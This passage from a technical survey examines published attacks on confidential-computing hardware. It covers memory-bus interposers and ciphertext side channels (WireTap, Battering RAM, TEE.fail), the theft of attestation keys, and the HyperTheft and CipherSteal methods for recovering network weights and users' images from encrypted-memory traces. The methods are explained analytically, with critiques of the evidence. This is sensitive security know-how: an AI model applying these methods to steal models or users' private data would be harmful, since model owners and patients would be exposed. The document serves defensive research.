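The conditional swap leaks because the program writes to the same address twice. Yan, Huang and colleagues show in *Relocate-Vote* how to compare data from different addresses. SEV-SNP gives the hypervisor a command for moving a guest's pages in physical memory. The encryption mask depends on the physical address, so moving a page changes its mask. A host can move several pages to one address in turn, compare them under the same mask, and count how often each ciphertext appears.

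This undoes part of the masks' protection. It works best on sparse data, in which one value, usually zero, is much more common than the rest. The outputs of a ReLU layer are often sparse, so a host might be able to find their zeros without waiting for the program to overwrite anything.

AMD has since added an option called Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen 5 processors. It pointed to the option in *SNPeek*, its reply to researchers who had built a toolkit for measuring what a malicious hypervisor can observe on production SEV-SNP machines. AMD said the toolkit's techniques were known and outside the protection it promises. The option closes the software route to the ciphertext on machines where it is available and enabled, but that route remains open on older EPYC servers.

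Wilke showed that a host on those older servers can also interrupt an SEV-SNP virtual machine after every instruction. This gives a real host nearly the view that *CIPHERSTEAL* assumes in its simulated traces, although the host still sees only data that has left the processor's caches.

### From software to the memory bus

A TDX machine keeps one extra bit for every 64-byte line of memory to mark whether the line belongs to a protected virtual machine. If the host's software reads a marked line, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. Wilke found a flaw in TDX's defence against interruption after each instruction, but even a host that stops the program frequently sees the same fixed pattern at every stop.

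The processor enforces this rule, so it does not apply to a device on the wires outside the chip. One such device is an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its motherboard slot, so that all the module's encrypted traffic passes through it.

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) describe Membuster, an attack on SGX that predates the ciphertext attacks. It ignores the encrypted data on the bus and records the memory addresses, which the processor sends unencrypted. They tested it on Hunspell, a spell checker, and Memcached, which stores data in memory for quick retrieval. A single uninterrupted run leaked most of the sensitive data with high accuracy. The addresses reveal the words being checked because a spell checker looks in different places for different words. Membuster would reveal much less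 about a constant-time network, whose addresses are the same for every input and every set of weights.

On machines with deterministic encryption, the data lines also leak information. Three sets of results in 2025 showed that an attacker could exploit this cheaply.

### WireTap

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack on SGX machines with DDR4 memory, the older of the two kinds in current servers. Its interposer copies the traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers could build the equipment from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. Old instruments cannot keep up with a modern server, so the researchers slowed the memory down, to 1,333 million transfers per second according to Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring equipment.

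The rest of the attack resembles CipherLeaks. The researchers wrote known values to memory, recorded the ciphertexts on the bus and built a dictionary. They used it to recover the ECDSA signing key of the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that signs a machine's attestation reports. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took 45 minutes.

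Intel describes the leaked data as low-entropy, meaning it takes few possible values. But a dictionary of ordinary 32-bit neural network weights would be enormous, so the attacks on networks rely on repeats in the ciphertext. WireTap shows that someone on an Intel server's memory bus can observe that ciphertext.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

An attacker can also use the memory hardware to get around the processor's access rules. If a protected address and an address belonging to the host lead to the same physical memory cell, the host's address is called an alias. The processor checks only the address, so it lets the host use the alias even though the cell contains the victim's ciphertext.

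BadRAM, a 2024 attack and part of Wilke's dissertation, created memory aliases after brief physical access to the memory modules. On SEV-SNP, the aliases let the host write to protected memory again, which the researchers used to forge attestation reports. SGX and TDX resisted the attack because they check for aliases at startup.

Battering RAM gets around a check of that kind by redirecting addresses only after the machine has started. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that behaves normally during startup and begins the redirection later, at the flip of a switch. KU Leuven says the module costs less than 50 euros. It works with DDR4 memory and, according to The Hacker News (2025), compromises both SGX and SEV-SNP. Intel says it gives the attacker arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX.

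Most of the damage comes from the missing integrity check, which lets the attacker restore an old ciphertext unnoticed. For an owner worried about model theft, the attacker's ability to read the ciphertext matters more. SGX keeps the host's software from accessing the ciphertext, but this protection no longer holds once the device is in place.

### TEE.fail

Both of these attacks worked only on DDR4 memory. Intel says that, among its processors, they affect only 3rd Gen Xeon platforms. TDX became generally available with the 5th Gen, which uses the faster DDR5, so no such attack worked against TDX until a few weeks later.

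Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, with the company Synkhronix, then extended WireTap to DDR5 in an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment again cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted keys from TDX and from SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding turned on. Ciphertext Hiding only restricts what the hypervisor can read, so the same ciphertext still travels over the memory bus.

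Intel lists its 4th and 5th Gen Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Together with the 3rd Gen processors that WireTap covers, these make up every Xeon Scalable generation since Intel removed the counters from SGX's memory encryption.

TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as the device, and the attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted by Schneier on Security. Control of the kernel helps the attacker get around the caches, which would otherwise hide many writes. The researchers forced data out of the caches and into memory, and controlled the victim's progress so that their instruments recorded at the right moments. The host already controls the kernel, so this requirement hinders an intruder more than a dishonest operator.

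### What a stolen attestation key does to a model's owner

WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys without needing to analyse a neural network. For someone who sends a model to a remote machine, a stolen attestation key can be worse than any leak from the network's computation.

The owner sends the weights only after remote attestation, and the signature on the machine's report can be trusted only while the signing key stays inside the TEE.

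An attacker with the key can run an ordinary program outside any TEE and write a report that contains the expected hash. The signature is valid, so the owner's check succeeds. The encrypted channel ends in the attacker's program, so the owner sends the weights straight to the attacker, who gets white-box access without examining any collisions. Users who rely on the same check will also send the attacker their images or messages. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that the stolen keys allow any hacker to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

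The hash does not help, because the attacker can copy it from an honest report. An up-to-date machine would not look suspicious either. The TEE.fail researchers took a key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and used it to certify their own attestation keys. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* extends the concern to Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which many owners would want for a large network.

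An attacker can also extract a key from one genuine server in private, away from where the model is supposed to run, and use it to vouch for a different computer. This would deceive an owner who accepts any genuine processor, however well a cloud company guards its buildings. Accepting only machines on the company's own list is safer, provided that the list is accurate and nobody has taken a key from a listed machine.

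### Whether physical attacks count

After the 2025 demonstrations, AMD and Intel continued to exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. AMD had already noted in its 2022 guidance that an attacker on the memory bus might be able to exploit visible ciphertext, but it offered no guarantee against such an attacker.

The exclusion has a technical basis. Wilke writes that memory encryption is mainly meant to stop someone from reading data directly off the memory modules, for instance after a sudden restart. Deterministic encryption is good enough against this attacker, who gets a single snapshot and so has no earlier ciphertext from the same address to compare. An interposer captures millions of snapshots, and the large-memory designs gave up the counters that would have made comparing them useless.

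Critics object that excluding physical attacks leaves out the cloud operator. Customers buy protected virtual machines so that they need not trust the operator, who owns the motherboards. Li, Wilke and colleagues therefore treat physical access as part of the standard threat model for these machines. Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven, one of the researchers behind Battering RAM, also objects to excluding attackers who have limited access to a server's motherboard.

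The demonstrations are strong evidence of what an attacker can do, whatever a vendor guarantees, because they ran on commercial servers with cheap equipment. They don't show how often anyone would get the chance. An administrator who works remotely in a large data centre cannot install an interposer. On Intel machines, and on AMD machines with Ciphertext Hiding, the TEE therefore still narrows the group of people who could read the ciphertext from everyone with control of the host to those who can also open the server.

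This reduction does not happen when the customer owns the machine. A company that ships its network on hardware with deterministic encryption should assume that the hardware's owner can read the ciphertext.

### Ciphertext access by platform

The table lists what each platform's design and the published attacks imply. The evidence is most limited for Arm, because the three bus attacks of 2025 targeted Intel and AMD machines. Wilke counts Arm's CCA among the deterministic designs and names SEV as the only one that lets host software read the raw ciphertext.

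| Platform | Encryption type | Ciphertext readable by host software | Ciphertext readable by physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Intel SGX, with small enclave memory | Changes with every write | No | Yes, but repeated values do not show |
| Intel SGX from 3rd Gen Xeon Scalable | Deterministic | No, unless a device such as Battering RAM creates aliases | Yes: WireTap on DDR4, TEE.fail on DDR5 |
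| Intel TDX | Deterministic | No, the host reads a fixed pattern | Yes: TEE.fail |
| AMD SEV-SNP before Zen 5 | Deterministic | Yes: CipherLeaks and the 2022 study | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 with Ciphertext Hiding | Deterministic | No | Yes: TEE.fail |
| Arm CCA | Deterministic | Apparently not | Probably, judging by the design |

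## Experiments that recover a network's weights from ciphertext

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan and colleagues tried to recover a network's weights from a trace of a TEE's ciphertext. They attacked whole networks that classify images or predict share prices, and the shielded part of a Vision Transformer, an image network built from the same kind of layers as a language model. Their attacker knows only what sort of input the victim network takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it outputs a class or a number. The attacker sends no queries and has no images from the classes the victim distinguishes.

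Earlier hardware attacks had more requirements. According to Yuan and colleagues, DeepEM and DeepSteal both needed to know the victim network's structure, and both needed examples from its classes and many queries. DeepEM measured a chip's electromagnetic emissions and worked on networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. DeepSteal used Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours, and worked on networks with low-precision weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from SGX enclaves through software side channels, without using ciphertext.

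### Why the trace does not give exact weights

A network's weights affect the trace much less directly than the bits of a cryptographic key do. The program loads the weights into memory before the run starts, so they cause no collisions. The collisions come from a small share of the intermediate results, each of which mixes many weights with the user's input.

Recovering only some of a network's weights may be useless, even though part of a key is often enough to break a cipher. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which one to five wrong weights out of about ten million reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. This is the worst case, because the experiments were sabotage attacks that searched for the most damaging changes. The same paper also cites research in which a network kept working after more than 90 per cent of its weights became zero. The bigger obstacle is that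 the trace contains no direct information about most weights.

To see how weights relate to performance, the researchers trained 40,000 two-layer networks on the toy task of deciding whether exactly one of two numbers is positive. The networks' accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent, which is random guessing, to more than 99.9 per cent. When each set of weights was plotted as a point on a plane, the points with more than 80 per cent accuracy lay scattered in separate places. The researchers concluded that a slight change to the weights can break a working network, and that very different weights can do the same job.

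The plot is weak evidence for the first conclusion, because projecting many dimensions onto two can place distant points side by side. The second conclusion is well supported, because training the same network twice produces different weights that work about equally well.

An attacker can't find weights that function like the victim's by training a surrogate to produce the same collisions, because training relies on gradients. A collision either happens or doesn't, so a small change to a weight usually leaves the trace unchanged and doesn't show which direction to adjust the weight.

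### A network that generates weights

Yuan and colleagues instead built a hyper-network, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It has two parts. An encoder E turns the trace s into a list z of 64 numbers, and a decoder D expands z into a full set of weights Ŵ for the surrogate:

Ŵ = D(E(s))

Both parts are plain three-layer networks with ReLU. The decoder is a set of decoders, one for each layer of the surrogate, which all receive the same z.

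The middle is narrow so that the encoder keeps only what helps with the task, because a trace can contain millions of records, most of them irrelevant. If each number in z takes 32 bits, z holds at most 2,048 bits. The surrogate has far more than 2,048 weights, so most of the information in them must come from the decoder, which learns during training what working weights look like.

### Training on the attacker's own tasks

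In the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers set aside two classes for the victim and left the attacker the other eight. To train this generator, the attacker first trains an ordinary classifier for each of the 28 possible pairs of those eight classes. These classifiers stand in for victims. The attacker owns them, so recording their traces requires no access to anyone's TEE.

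Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick a pair, run its practice network on one image that was not in its training set, and record the trace.
2. Feed the trace to the generator and put the resulting weights into the surrogate.
3. Show the surrogate a labelled image from the same pair and measure its error.
4. Use the error to adjust the encoder and decoder.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the D and E that minimise

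L(F, φ), where F has the weights Ŵ = D(E(s))

F is the surrogate, φ the pair's training images and L the loss. For classification, L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. For share prices, L is the squared error. The loss does not depend on how close Ŵ is to the practice network's real weights, so the generator can produce any weights that solve the task.

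In an early version, each step used all of a pair's training images. The generator rarely converged, apparently because adapting fully to one pair undid what it had learned from the last. Using a single image per step fixed this. Training took seven and a half hours on one consumer graphics card (30 passes of 15 minutes each), and the attacker has to do it only once for each type of input.

In the attack, the generator receives a trace from a victim network whose two classes it has never seen. It has to produce weights for a new task, which is much harder than recognising one of the 28 tasks it has already seen.

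*HyperTheft* does not explain how the researchers fitted the victims' traces to the encoder. An encoder of this kind accepts a fixed number of inputs. The practice networks have the surrogate's simple structure, but the victims include much deeper networks that write to different addresses and produce traces of different lengths. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment would have to look for this step in the researchers' published code.

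### From two classes to ten

To steal a ten-class classifier, the attacker treats it as ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per class. The attacker generates a surrogate for each and takes the answer of the most confident surrogate.

In each step of the generator's training, the class of the image that produced the trace is labelled "yes" and the other class is labelled "no". A trace from a cat photograph should therefore lead to a surrogate that classifies images as cat or not cat, and ten traces, one from each of ten classes, should lead to all ten surrogates.

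An attacker needs at least ten runs to see each of ten classes once. If users' inputs fall into the classes at random and equally often, the average is about 29 runs, or about 7,500 with 1,000 classes. The attacker must also work out which traces come from which class, and *HyperTheft* does not explain how someone who sees neither inputs nor answers would do this.

The researchers improved the surrogates by voting. They added random noise to z, which made the decoder produce different weights from the same trace, and took the most common answer among 5, 11 or 21 versions. A ten-class task with 21 votes therefore requires 210 small networks.

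### Results for whole networks

The tests covered 17 combinations of network and task. For each combination, the researchers tried five choices of victim classes and ran the victim 100 times per choice, which gave 8,500 sets of weights. They report the range of results, not the average. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the victim give the same prediction, right or wrong.

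The table shows the results for ResNet, a widely used image network. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The small surrogate has five layers, and the deeper one has eight.

| Task | Surrogate | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 classes | Small | 94–98% | 84–91% | 86–92% |
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | Small | 90–95% | 86–89% | 88–90% |
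| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | Small | 90–95% | 78–82% | 78–86% |
| ImageNet, 2 classes | Small | 90–95% | 77–86% | 78–88% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Small | 90–95% | 68–73% | 70–75% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Deeper | 90–95% | 76–83% | 79–84% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Small, 5 votes | 90–95% | 85–87% | 85–88% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Small, 11 votes | 90–95% | 88–89% | 89–92% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Small, 21 votes | 90–95% | 91–94% | 93–95% |

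Random guessing scores 50 per cent with two classes and 10 per cent with ten, so even the weakest of these surrogates learned a great deal. The paper's headline range of 77 to 97 per cent excludes that weakest result. LeNet, an older and smaller image network, gave similar results on the two-class tasks. Four other image networks, VGG, SqueezeNet, MobileNet and DenseNet, yielded ten-class surrogates with 88 to 93 per cent accuracy after 11 votes.

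The ImageNet rows report the most demanding test. The researchers trained the generator only on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and removed any ImageNet class that also appears in CIFAR-10. The attack therefore worked on a different dataset from the one used for training.

With 21 votes, the small surrogates matched the victim, which is surprising for networks that never saw an image from its classes. The noise behind the votes contains no information about the victim, so voting can only cancel out the generator's random errors. Taking the 21 votes from separate traces gave 92 to 94 per cent, almost the same as taking them all from one trace. In the earlier ReLU exercise, each new input narrowed down the weights, so more traces might still help if the attacker fed them to the generator together. This experiment did not try that.

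Yuan and colleagues note that fidelity is usually higher than accuracy, and take this as a sign that the trace reveals how the victim behaves on particular inputs. With two classes, fidelity exceeds accuracy only if the surrogate repeats more than half of the victim's mistakes. A surrogate that was right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the victim, would repeat only 20 per cent of them. But some images are hard for every network. A blurred photograph of a cat could fool both networks even if the surrogate had learned nothing about the victim's weights.

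The share-price results look the strongest but are the weakest evidence that the attack works. The victim was an LSTM, a network for sequences, with a mean squared error of 1.46 to 1.95 on prices that vary over a range of about 100. The surrogate's error was 1.49 to 1.97. Its fidelity, the proportion of its predictions that differed from the victim's by less than 2, was 90 to 93 per cent. Share prices usually change little from one day to the next, so a program that repeated the latest price might also do well on both measures. The paper does not include this comparison.

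Knowing the victim's structure hardly helped the attack. With ResNet itself as the surrogate, accuracy was 77 to 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 pairs. On the ten-class task it was 77 to 83 per cent, about the same as with the deeper generic surrogate. The number of collisions doesn't seem to limit the attack either. Networks compiled with Glow produce more collisions than PyTorch networks, but the attack on ResNet with CIFAR-10 pairs reached only 78 to 79 per cent under Glow.

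### Results for a partly shielded Vision Transformer

A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches. Its self-attention layers combine information from different patches, and the layers between them process each patch separately. Yuan and colleagues considered a whole ViT too large for a TEE, so they shielded only the self-attention layers. The attacker could read all the other weights and had to generate only the shielded ones.

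| Task | Votes | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 classes | 1 | 91–97% | 91–98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 1 | 79–88% | 80–87% |
| ImageNet, 2 classes | 1 | 78–87% | 80–87% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 1 | 78–85% | 77–86% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 11 | 90–94% | 91–94% |

The shielded part was no safer than a fully shielded network. One reason is that the attacker can use a surrogate of exactly the right shape, because ViT's design is public and the unshielded layers before and after an attention layer reveal its input and output sizes.

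The public weights may also reveal something about the hidden ones, since the owner trained them together. Transformers need careful safeguards against memorising their training data, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. An attacker training a ViT from scratch would want to know which safeguards the owner used. Giving the generator this information made almost no difference (79 to 87 per cent on CIFAR-10 pairs), and the researchers suggest that the public weights already reflect the owner's choice of safeguards.

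These results lack a baseline. The attacker starts with most of a working network, including the final classification layer, so the network might do better than guessing even if its attention layers came from another ViT or held the same average weights for every victim. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 79 to 88 per cent came from the ciphertext. The comparison with whole networks is also imprecise, because the two experiments used different surrogates and recorded traces differently.

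### What an attacker can do with the surrogate

An attacker who has images from the victim's classes can improve the surrogate by querying the victim and training on the labels it returns. Yuan and colleagues measured the number of queries as a percentage of the victim's training set. When trained from scratch, the small surrogate needed at least 80 per cent to match the victim's accuracy of 90 to 95 per cent, and at least 70 per cent to match the accuracy the generator had achieved with no queries. When it started from the generated weights, it needed about 15 per cent to match the victim. For a victim trained on 10,000 images, that would be about 1,500 queries instead of at least 8,000.

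Some of this saving might not come from the leak. A network already trained on other photographs usually needs fewer new examples, so attackers rarely start from scratch. Here the attacker has eight classes of such photographs. A fair comparison would start the other surrogate from a network trained on those eight classes, but the paper does not include that comparison.

The surrogates also helped with membership inference. The researchers gave each surrogate a mixture of images, half of them from the victim's training set, and passed the outputs of all its layers to an existing attack tool. The tool was right 57 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and 67 to 81 per cent with full access to the victim's weights. The surrogates therefore gave the attacker about 40 to 60 per cent of the advantage over guessing that the real weights gave.

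The 50 per cent baseline is slightly too low. If a victim model correctly classifies all of its training images and 90 to 95 per cent of new ones, the earlier rule of guessing "member" whenever the predicted label is correct succeeds 52.5 to 55 per cent of the time. The attack's result of about 66 per cent on MNIST is still well above that range, but much of the apparent gain on CIFAR-10, where it reached 57 to 58 per cent, could disappear.

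The last test concerned sabotage by bit flips, for which an attacker must first find the network's critical weights. The researchers gave the surrogate the victim's structure, located the critical weights in both networks, and checked how many were in the same positions. They report a precision of 12 to 64 per cent and a recall of 93 to 99 per cent, but they swap the usual definitions of the two terms. In standard terms, the precision is 93 to 99 per cent, so nearly every weight that looks critical in the surrogate is critical in the victim. The recall is 12 to 64 per cent, so the surrogate misses many of the victim's critical weights. Precision matters more than recall for sabotage, because about ten flips can be enough and each flip takes considerable effort.

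The high overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the attack. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, moves a network's weights to new positions without changing its outputs, so there is no particular reason to expect two networks that do the same job to have their critical weights in the same places. Perhaps those weights cluster in certain layers of any LeNet or ResNet, in which case an attacker could find them by training a network of the same structure, without using the ciphertext. The paper doesn't test this. The researchers also didn't flip any bits inside a TEE, which they say may bring further difficulties.

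### Do the surrogates come from the weights or the input?

A trace depends on the input as well as the weights. Because of the labelling rule, the generator has to determine from the trace what kind of image the victim was processing in order to identify the "yes" class. It might then produce a classifier for images like that one while hardly using the victim's weights. Learning a new class from a single example in this way is called one-shot learning.

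The traces contain enough information to make this possible. In *CIPHERSTEAL*, Yuan and colleagues recover users' inputs from the same kind of trace. But 80 per cent accuracy in one-shot learning would be impressive for a generator trained on only eight classes, so the weights may well contribute.

The choice of defence depends on whether the surrogates come from the weights or the inputs. If they come from the weights, the network's owner is losing what they paid to train. If they come from the inputs, the attacker is learning the task from users' images, and might do so even if the network in the TEE had been trained for something else.

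Two controls could separate these explanations:

- **Untrained victims.** Repeat the whole experiment, including the generator's training, with networks whose weights are random. If the surrogates still work, the information must come from the images.
- **Twin victims.** Train two victims on the same classes from different random starting points, and run both on the same image. If each surrogate shares more mistakes with its own victim than with the other, the trace must reveal something about the weights, because nothing else differs.

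The conference paper reports neither. Yuan's thesis contains a longer version with a test of missing records, a geometric proof and a list of leaking PyTorch functions, but it has no such control either. The 100 runs for each victim varied the input while keeping the weights fixed, and accuracy changed by only a few percentage points, so the attack doesn't depend on a lucky choice of image. These runs don't show which information the generator used.

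Until someone runs these controls, the results support only the claim that a trace from a shielded network helps an attacker build a surrogate that performs the same task, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

### Simulated traces and real machines

Yuan and colleagues simulated the ciphertext traces for the whole networks by logging each write with a tool called Intel Pin. They had planned to record real traces by interrupting an AMD virtual machine after each instruction, but the available tool did not yet work with the firmware they needed. They say the simulated and real traces were identical for the programs on which they could compare them.

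A real attacker might miss some writes because several instructions can run between two interruptions. Yuan's thesis simulates this by keeping only every 8th, 16th, 32nd or 64th write. The small surrogate still reached 83 to 89 per cent accuracy at the first three settings. With every 64th write, accuracy fell to 72 to 83 per cent, and 11 votes raised it to 86 to 89 per cent.

This is good evidence that the attack tolerates missing records, but it doesn't show whether the attack would still work with a processor's caches. Dropping writes at regular intervals samples the whole run evenly, whereas a cache mainly hides writes that the program soon overwrites, and many collisions occur among those writes.

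The thesis is also inconsistent about noise. Its chapter on stealing inputs reports that PyTorch's multithreading causes random collisions, while its chapter on stealing weights reports none and attributes this to each thread working on its own region of memory. The chapters may describe different functions or settings, but the thesis relies on the second account to treat the traces as free of noise.

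For the ViT, the researchers used the CipherLeaks method, which captures ciphertext when the victim moves from one memory page to another. Its traces are much coarser, so the good results suggest that an attacker doesn't need a record of every write. The lack of a baseline for the attention layers weakens this evidence.

Park, Kong and colleagues object in *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026) that the attack is limited to AMD processors, that on SGX it would require physical access, which adds noise, and that AMD can block the CipherLeaks method with a microcode patch. They are right about physical access, but the other two objections are weaker. WireTap and TEE.fail have since read deterministic ciphertext from Intel servers, and AMD's patch protects only the saved registers, while a network's intermediate results are in ordinary memory. Park and colleagues also note that the attack does better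 when the attacker knows the victim network's structure, and their own method recovers structures from SGX enclaves. According to the figures in *HyperTheft*, knowing the structure would help mainly with the ten-class task, where a deeper surrogate did just as well.

### Larger networks

None of the experiments used a language model or a task with more than ten classes, although ImageNet's standard task has 1,000. Yuan notes that self-attention is a building block of language models, which makes it reasonable to expect that they leak too, but this does not establish that the generator could exploit the leak.

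The decoder is the main difficulty because its last layer has a separate output for each weight it generates, each with its own connections to the layer before. If that earlier layer had 64 units, a surrogate with one million weights would require a decoder with at least 64 million weights, and a language model with seven billion weights would require one with at least 448 billion. An attacker could generate the weights in pieces, or attack only a small shielded part, but would then need new experiments to show that the pieces work together.

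## Experiments that recover a network's inputs from ciphertext

A patient whose chest X-ray is processed by a network in a TEE wants the X-ray to stay secret, even if the weights leak. In *CIPHERSTEAL*, Yuan and colleagues tried to recover such inputs from ciphertext traces. They also tried to recover training images, which are expensive to collect and label and could help a thief train a similar network.

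The researchers did not try to recover every pixel. A portrait with a few wrong pixels in the background still shows whose face it is, whereas a few wrong bits can make a cryptographic key useless. Neighbouring pixels are also often similar, so an attacker can fill gaps with plausible guesses.

### Recording traces of known images

The attacker first sends known images to the victim network and records a trace of each run, then uses these pairs to train their own networks to convert traces into images. When a user later submits an unknown image, the attacker records a single trace and converts it. The training doesn't use the labels that the victim returns, so the known images can come from classes the victim doesn't recognise.

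Unlike the attack in *HyperTheft*, this one requires queries to the victim network. An outsider couldn't prepare it against a hospital that accepts queries only from its own staff, but a dishonest company that runs the service can query it freely. The attacker also has to prepare separately for each victim network. Training on one consumer graphics card took about 15 minutes for handwritten digits, five hours for photographs in 100 classes, and three hours for most other tasks. After training, recovering about 100 inputs took less than a second.

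The researchers tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge has images from every class the victim handles, but not the victim's own images. One with partial knowledge has images from some of the classes, such as the digits 0 to 4 when the victim classifies 0 to 9. One with zero knowledge has images from none of them, for instance only healthy X-rays when the victim distinguishes 14 diseases. Even this attacker needs images of the same general kind, because face photos would not help to recover X-rays.

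### A blurred image from the trace

Let s be the trace and x the image that produced it. A first network, N₁, turns the trace into an image:

h = N₁(s)

Training adjusts N₁ to bring h as close as possible to x. The simplest measure of closeness is the average squared difference between their pixels.

The result is blurred because the trace doesn't fully determine the image. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) given the trace, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, which is grey. For handwritten digits, h was already legible. For faces, X-rays and photographs it was usually unrecognisable, so the attack needs a second step to restore the detail.

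### A search for a realistic image

The second step looks for the most probable image x given the blur h. By Bayes' theorem,

p(x | h) = p(h | x) p(x) / p(h)

Since p(h) is the same for every candidate, the attacker can ignore it and look for

x* = argmax p(h | x) p(x)

This is the image that maximizes the probability of producing this blur multiplied by the probability of seeing such an image at all.

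Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blurred portrait could show a man in a cap or the same man bareheaded. The version with the cap fits the blur better, with p(h | x) = 0.9 against 0.3. But only 1 in 1,000 of the attacker's photos looks like that version, while 50 in 1,000 look like the bareheaded one. Multiplying each likelihood by its frequency gives 0.0009 for the cap and 0.015 for the bare head, so the search returns the bareheaded version.

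The attacker could instead train a network to map blur directly to image, learning p(x | h). Yuan and colleagues argue that p(h | x) is easier to learn because it only involves removing detail. The victim's task mainly determines which detail is removed. If a face-recognition network ignores which way a head is turned, the attacker's network can learn to discard that information from any collection of faces. A network that maps blur to image would have to guess the angle of each head. The other factor, p(x), doesn't depend on the victim, so the attacker can learn it once and reuse it.

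In practice, the attack never calculates these probabilities. A second network, N₂, learns to turn a sharp image into the blur that N₁ would produce. A generator G, trained on the attacker's images, turns a list of numbers u into a realistic image. The attacker then looks for the u that minimises

L(h, N₂(G(u)))

where L measures the difference between two images. In each round, G produces an image, N₂ blurs it, and the program compares the result with h and adjusts u. The images stay realistic because the search considers only what G can produce.

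A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the generator alongside a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The researchers also tried diffusion models, which often generate better images, but GANs worked best. They attribute this to the discriminator, which can keep the search away from invalid images. For video, N₁ produces each frame from the trace and the previous frame.

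### Results for images and video

The 13 networks that Yuan and colleagues count are experimental set-ups based on six designs, and some differ only in what the attacker knows. In the full- and partial-knowledge tests, the victim network's owner had half of each dataset's training images, and the attacker drew on the other half. The test images stood in for users' inputs.

The table uses two measures. "Same prediction" is the share of recovered inputs that the victim network labels the same as the originals. The face and photograph networks output lists of numbers instead of labels, so for them a recovery succeeds if its output is closer to the original's output than one random image's output is, which happens half the time by chance. For "right picture", a program compares the recovered input with 100 candidates from the same class, including the original. The recovery succeeds if the original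 is the most similar, which happens 1 per cent of the time by chance.

| Users' inputs | Attacker's knowledge | Same prediction, by chance | Same prediction, Glow / PyTorch | Right picture, Glow / PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Full | 10% | 98% / 67% | 98% / 69% |
| Digits | Partial | 10% | 95% / 60% | 97% / 64% |
| Digits | Zero | 20% | 98% / 63% | 98% / 65% |
| Faces | Zero | 50% | 98% / 82% | 87% / 70% |
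| Chest X-rays | Partial | 7% | 90% / 77% | 85% / 64% |
| Chest X-rays | Zero | 7% | 78% / 69% | 67% / 55% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | Full | 50% | 95% / 87% | 93% / 82% |
| Videos of six actions | Full | 17% | 43% / 34% | 52% / 37% |

The paper's main result is a success rate above 90 per cent in half of its more than 100 settings. This figure appears to combine measures with very different chance levels, so the individual rows are more informative.

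For digits, the software mattered much more than the attacker's knowledge. The victim gave the same prediction 91 to 98 per cent of the time under the compilers TVM and Glow, 60 to 67 per cent under PyTorch, and 51 to 60 per cent under TensorFlow. This agrees with the researchers' observation that compiled networks produce more collisions.

The victim network classified the action correctly in fewer than half of the recovered videos, although Yuan and colleagues write that they precisely recovered the person and the action in each video.

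### How much comes from the trace

The right-picture test is better evidence of leakage than a realistic picture, because a generator can produce a convincing face without any trace. If the trace contributed nothing, the original would rank first about 1 per cent of the time, but for faces it ranked first 70 to 87 per cent of the time.

Passing that test doesn't require much information, though, because picking one image out of 100 takes about seven bits. A recovered portrait might pass because the head angle, skin colour and background brightness are right, even if the generator invented the shape of the nose.

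The zero-knowledge results on digits are more convincing because the attacker's networks were trained only on the digits 5 to 9 and still recovered legible images of 0 to 4. The networks could not have learned those shapes from the attacker's data, so they must have come from the trace.

The X-ray results are harder to judge. A generator trained only on healthy chests should tend to remove signs of disease, yet the victim network gave the same diagnosis for 78 per cent of the images recovered under Glow. The 7 per cent chance level assumes that all 14 diseases are equally common. If one were much more common than the rest, always guessing it would score higher than 7 per cent, though probably not close to 78. No radiologist checked the recovered images, so the test doesn't show whether a doctor would find the same disease in them.

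Yuan and colleagues inspected 500 recovered faces by hand and show four that differ clearly from the originals: two are missing a cap and two are missing some lettering. They suggest that the victim model discarded these details when extracting facial features, or that the details were rare in the generator's training data. They argue that such details are usually not private. But lettering on a shirt can reveal someone's employer, and the same tendency to produce typical images could remove an unusual feature from a recovered X-ray.

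*CipherSteal* doesn't report either measure for the blurred images alone, which would show how much the search adds. Others could make this comparison using the attacked networks, traces and thousands of recovered examples available online at *Research Artifact of: CipherSteal*.

### Leaks during training and fine-tuning

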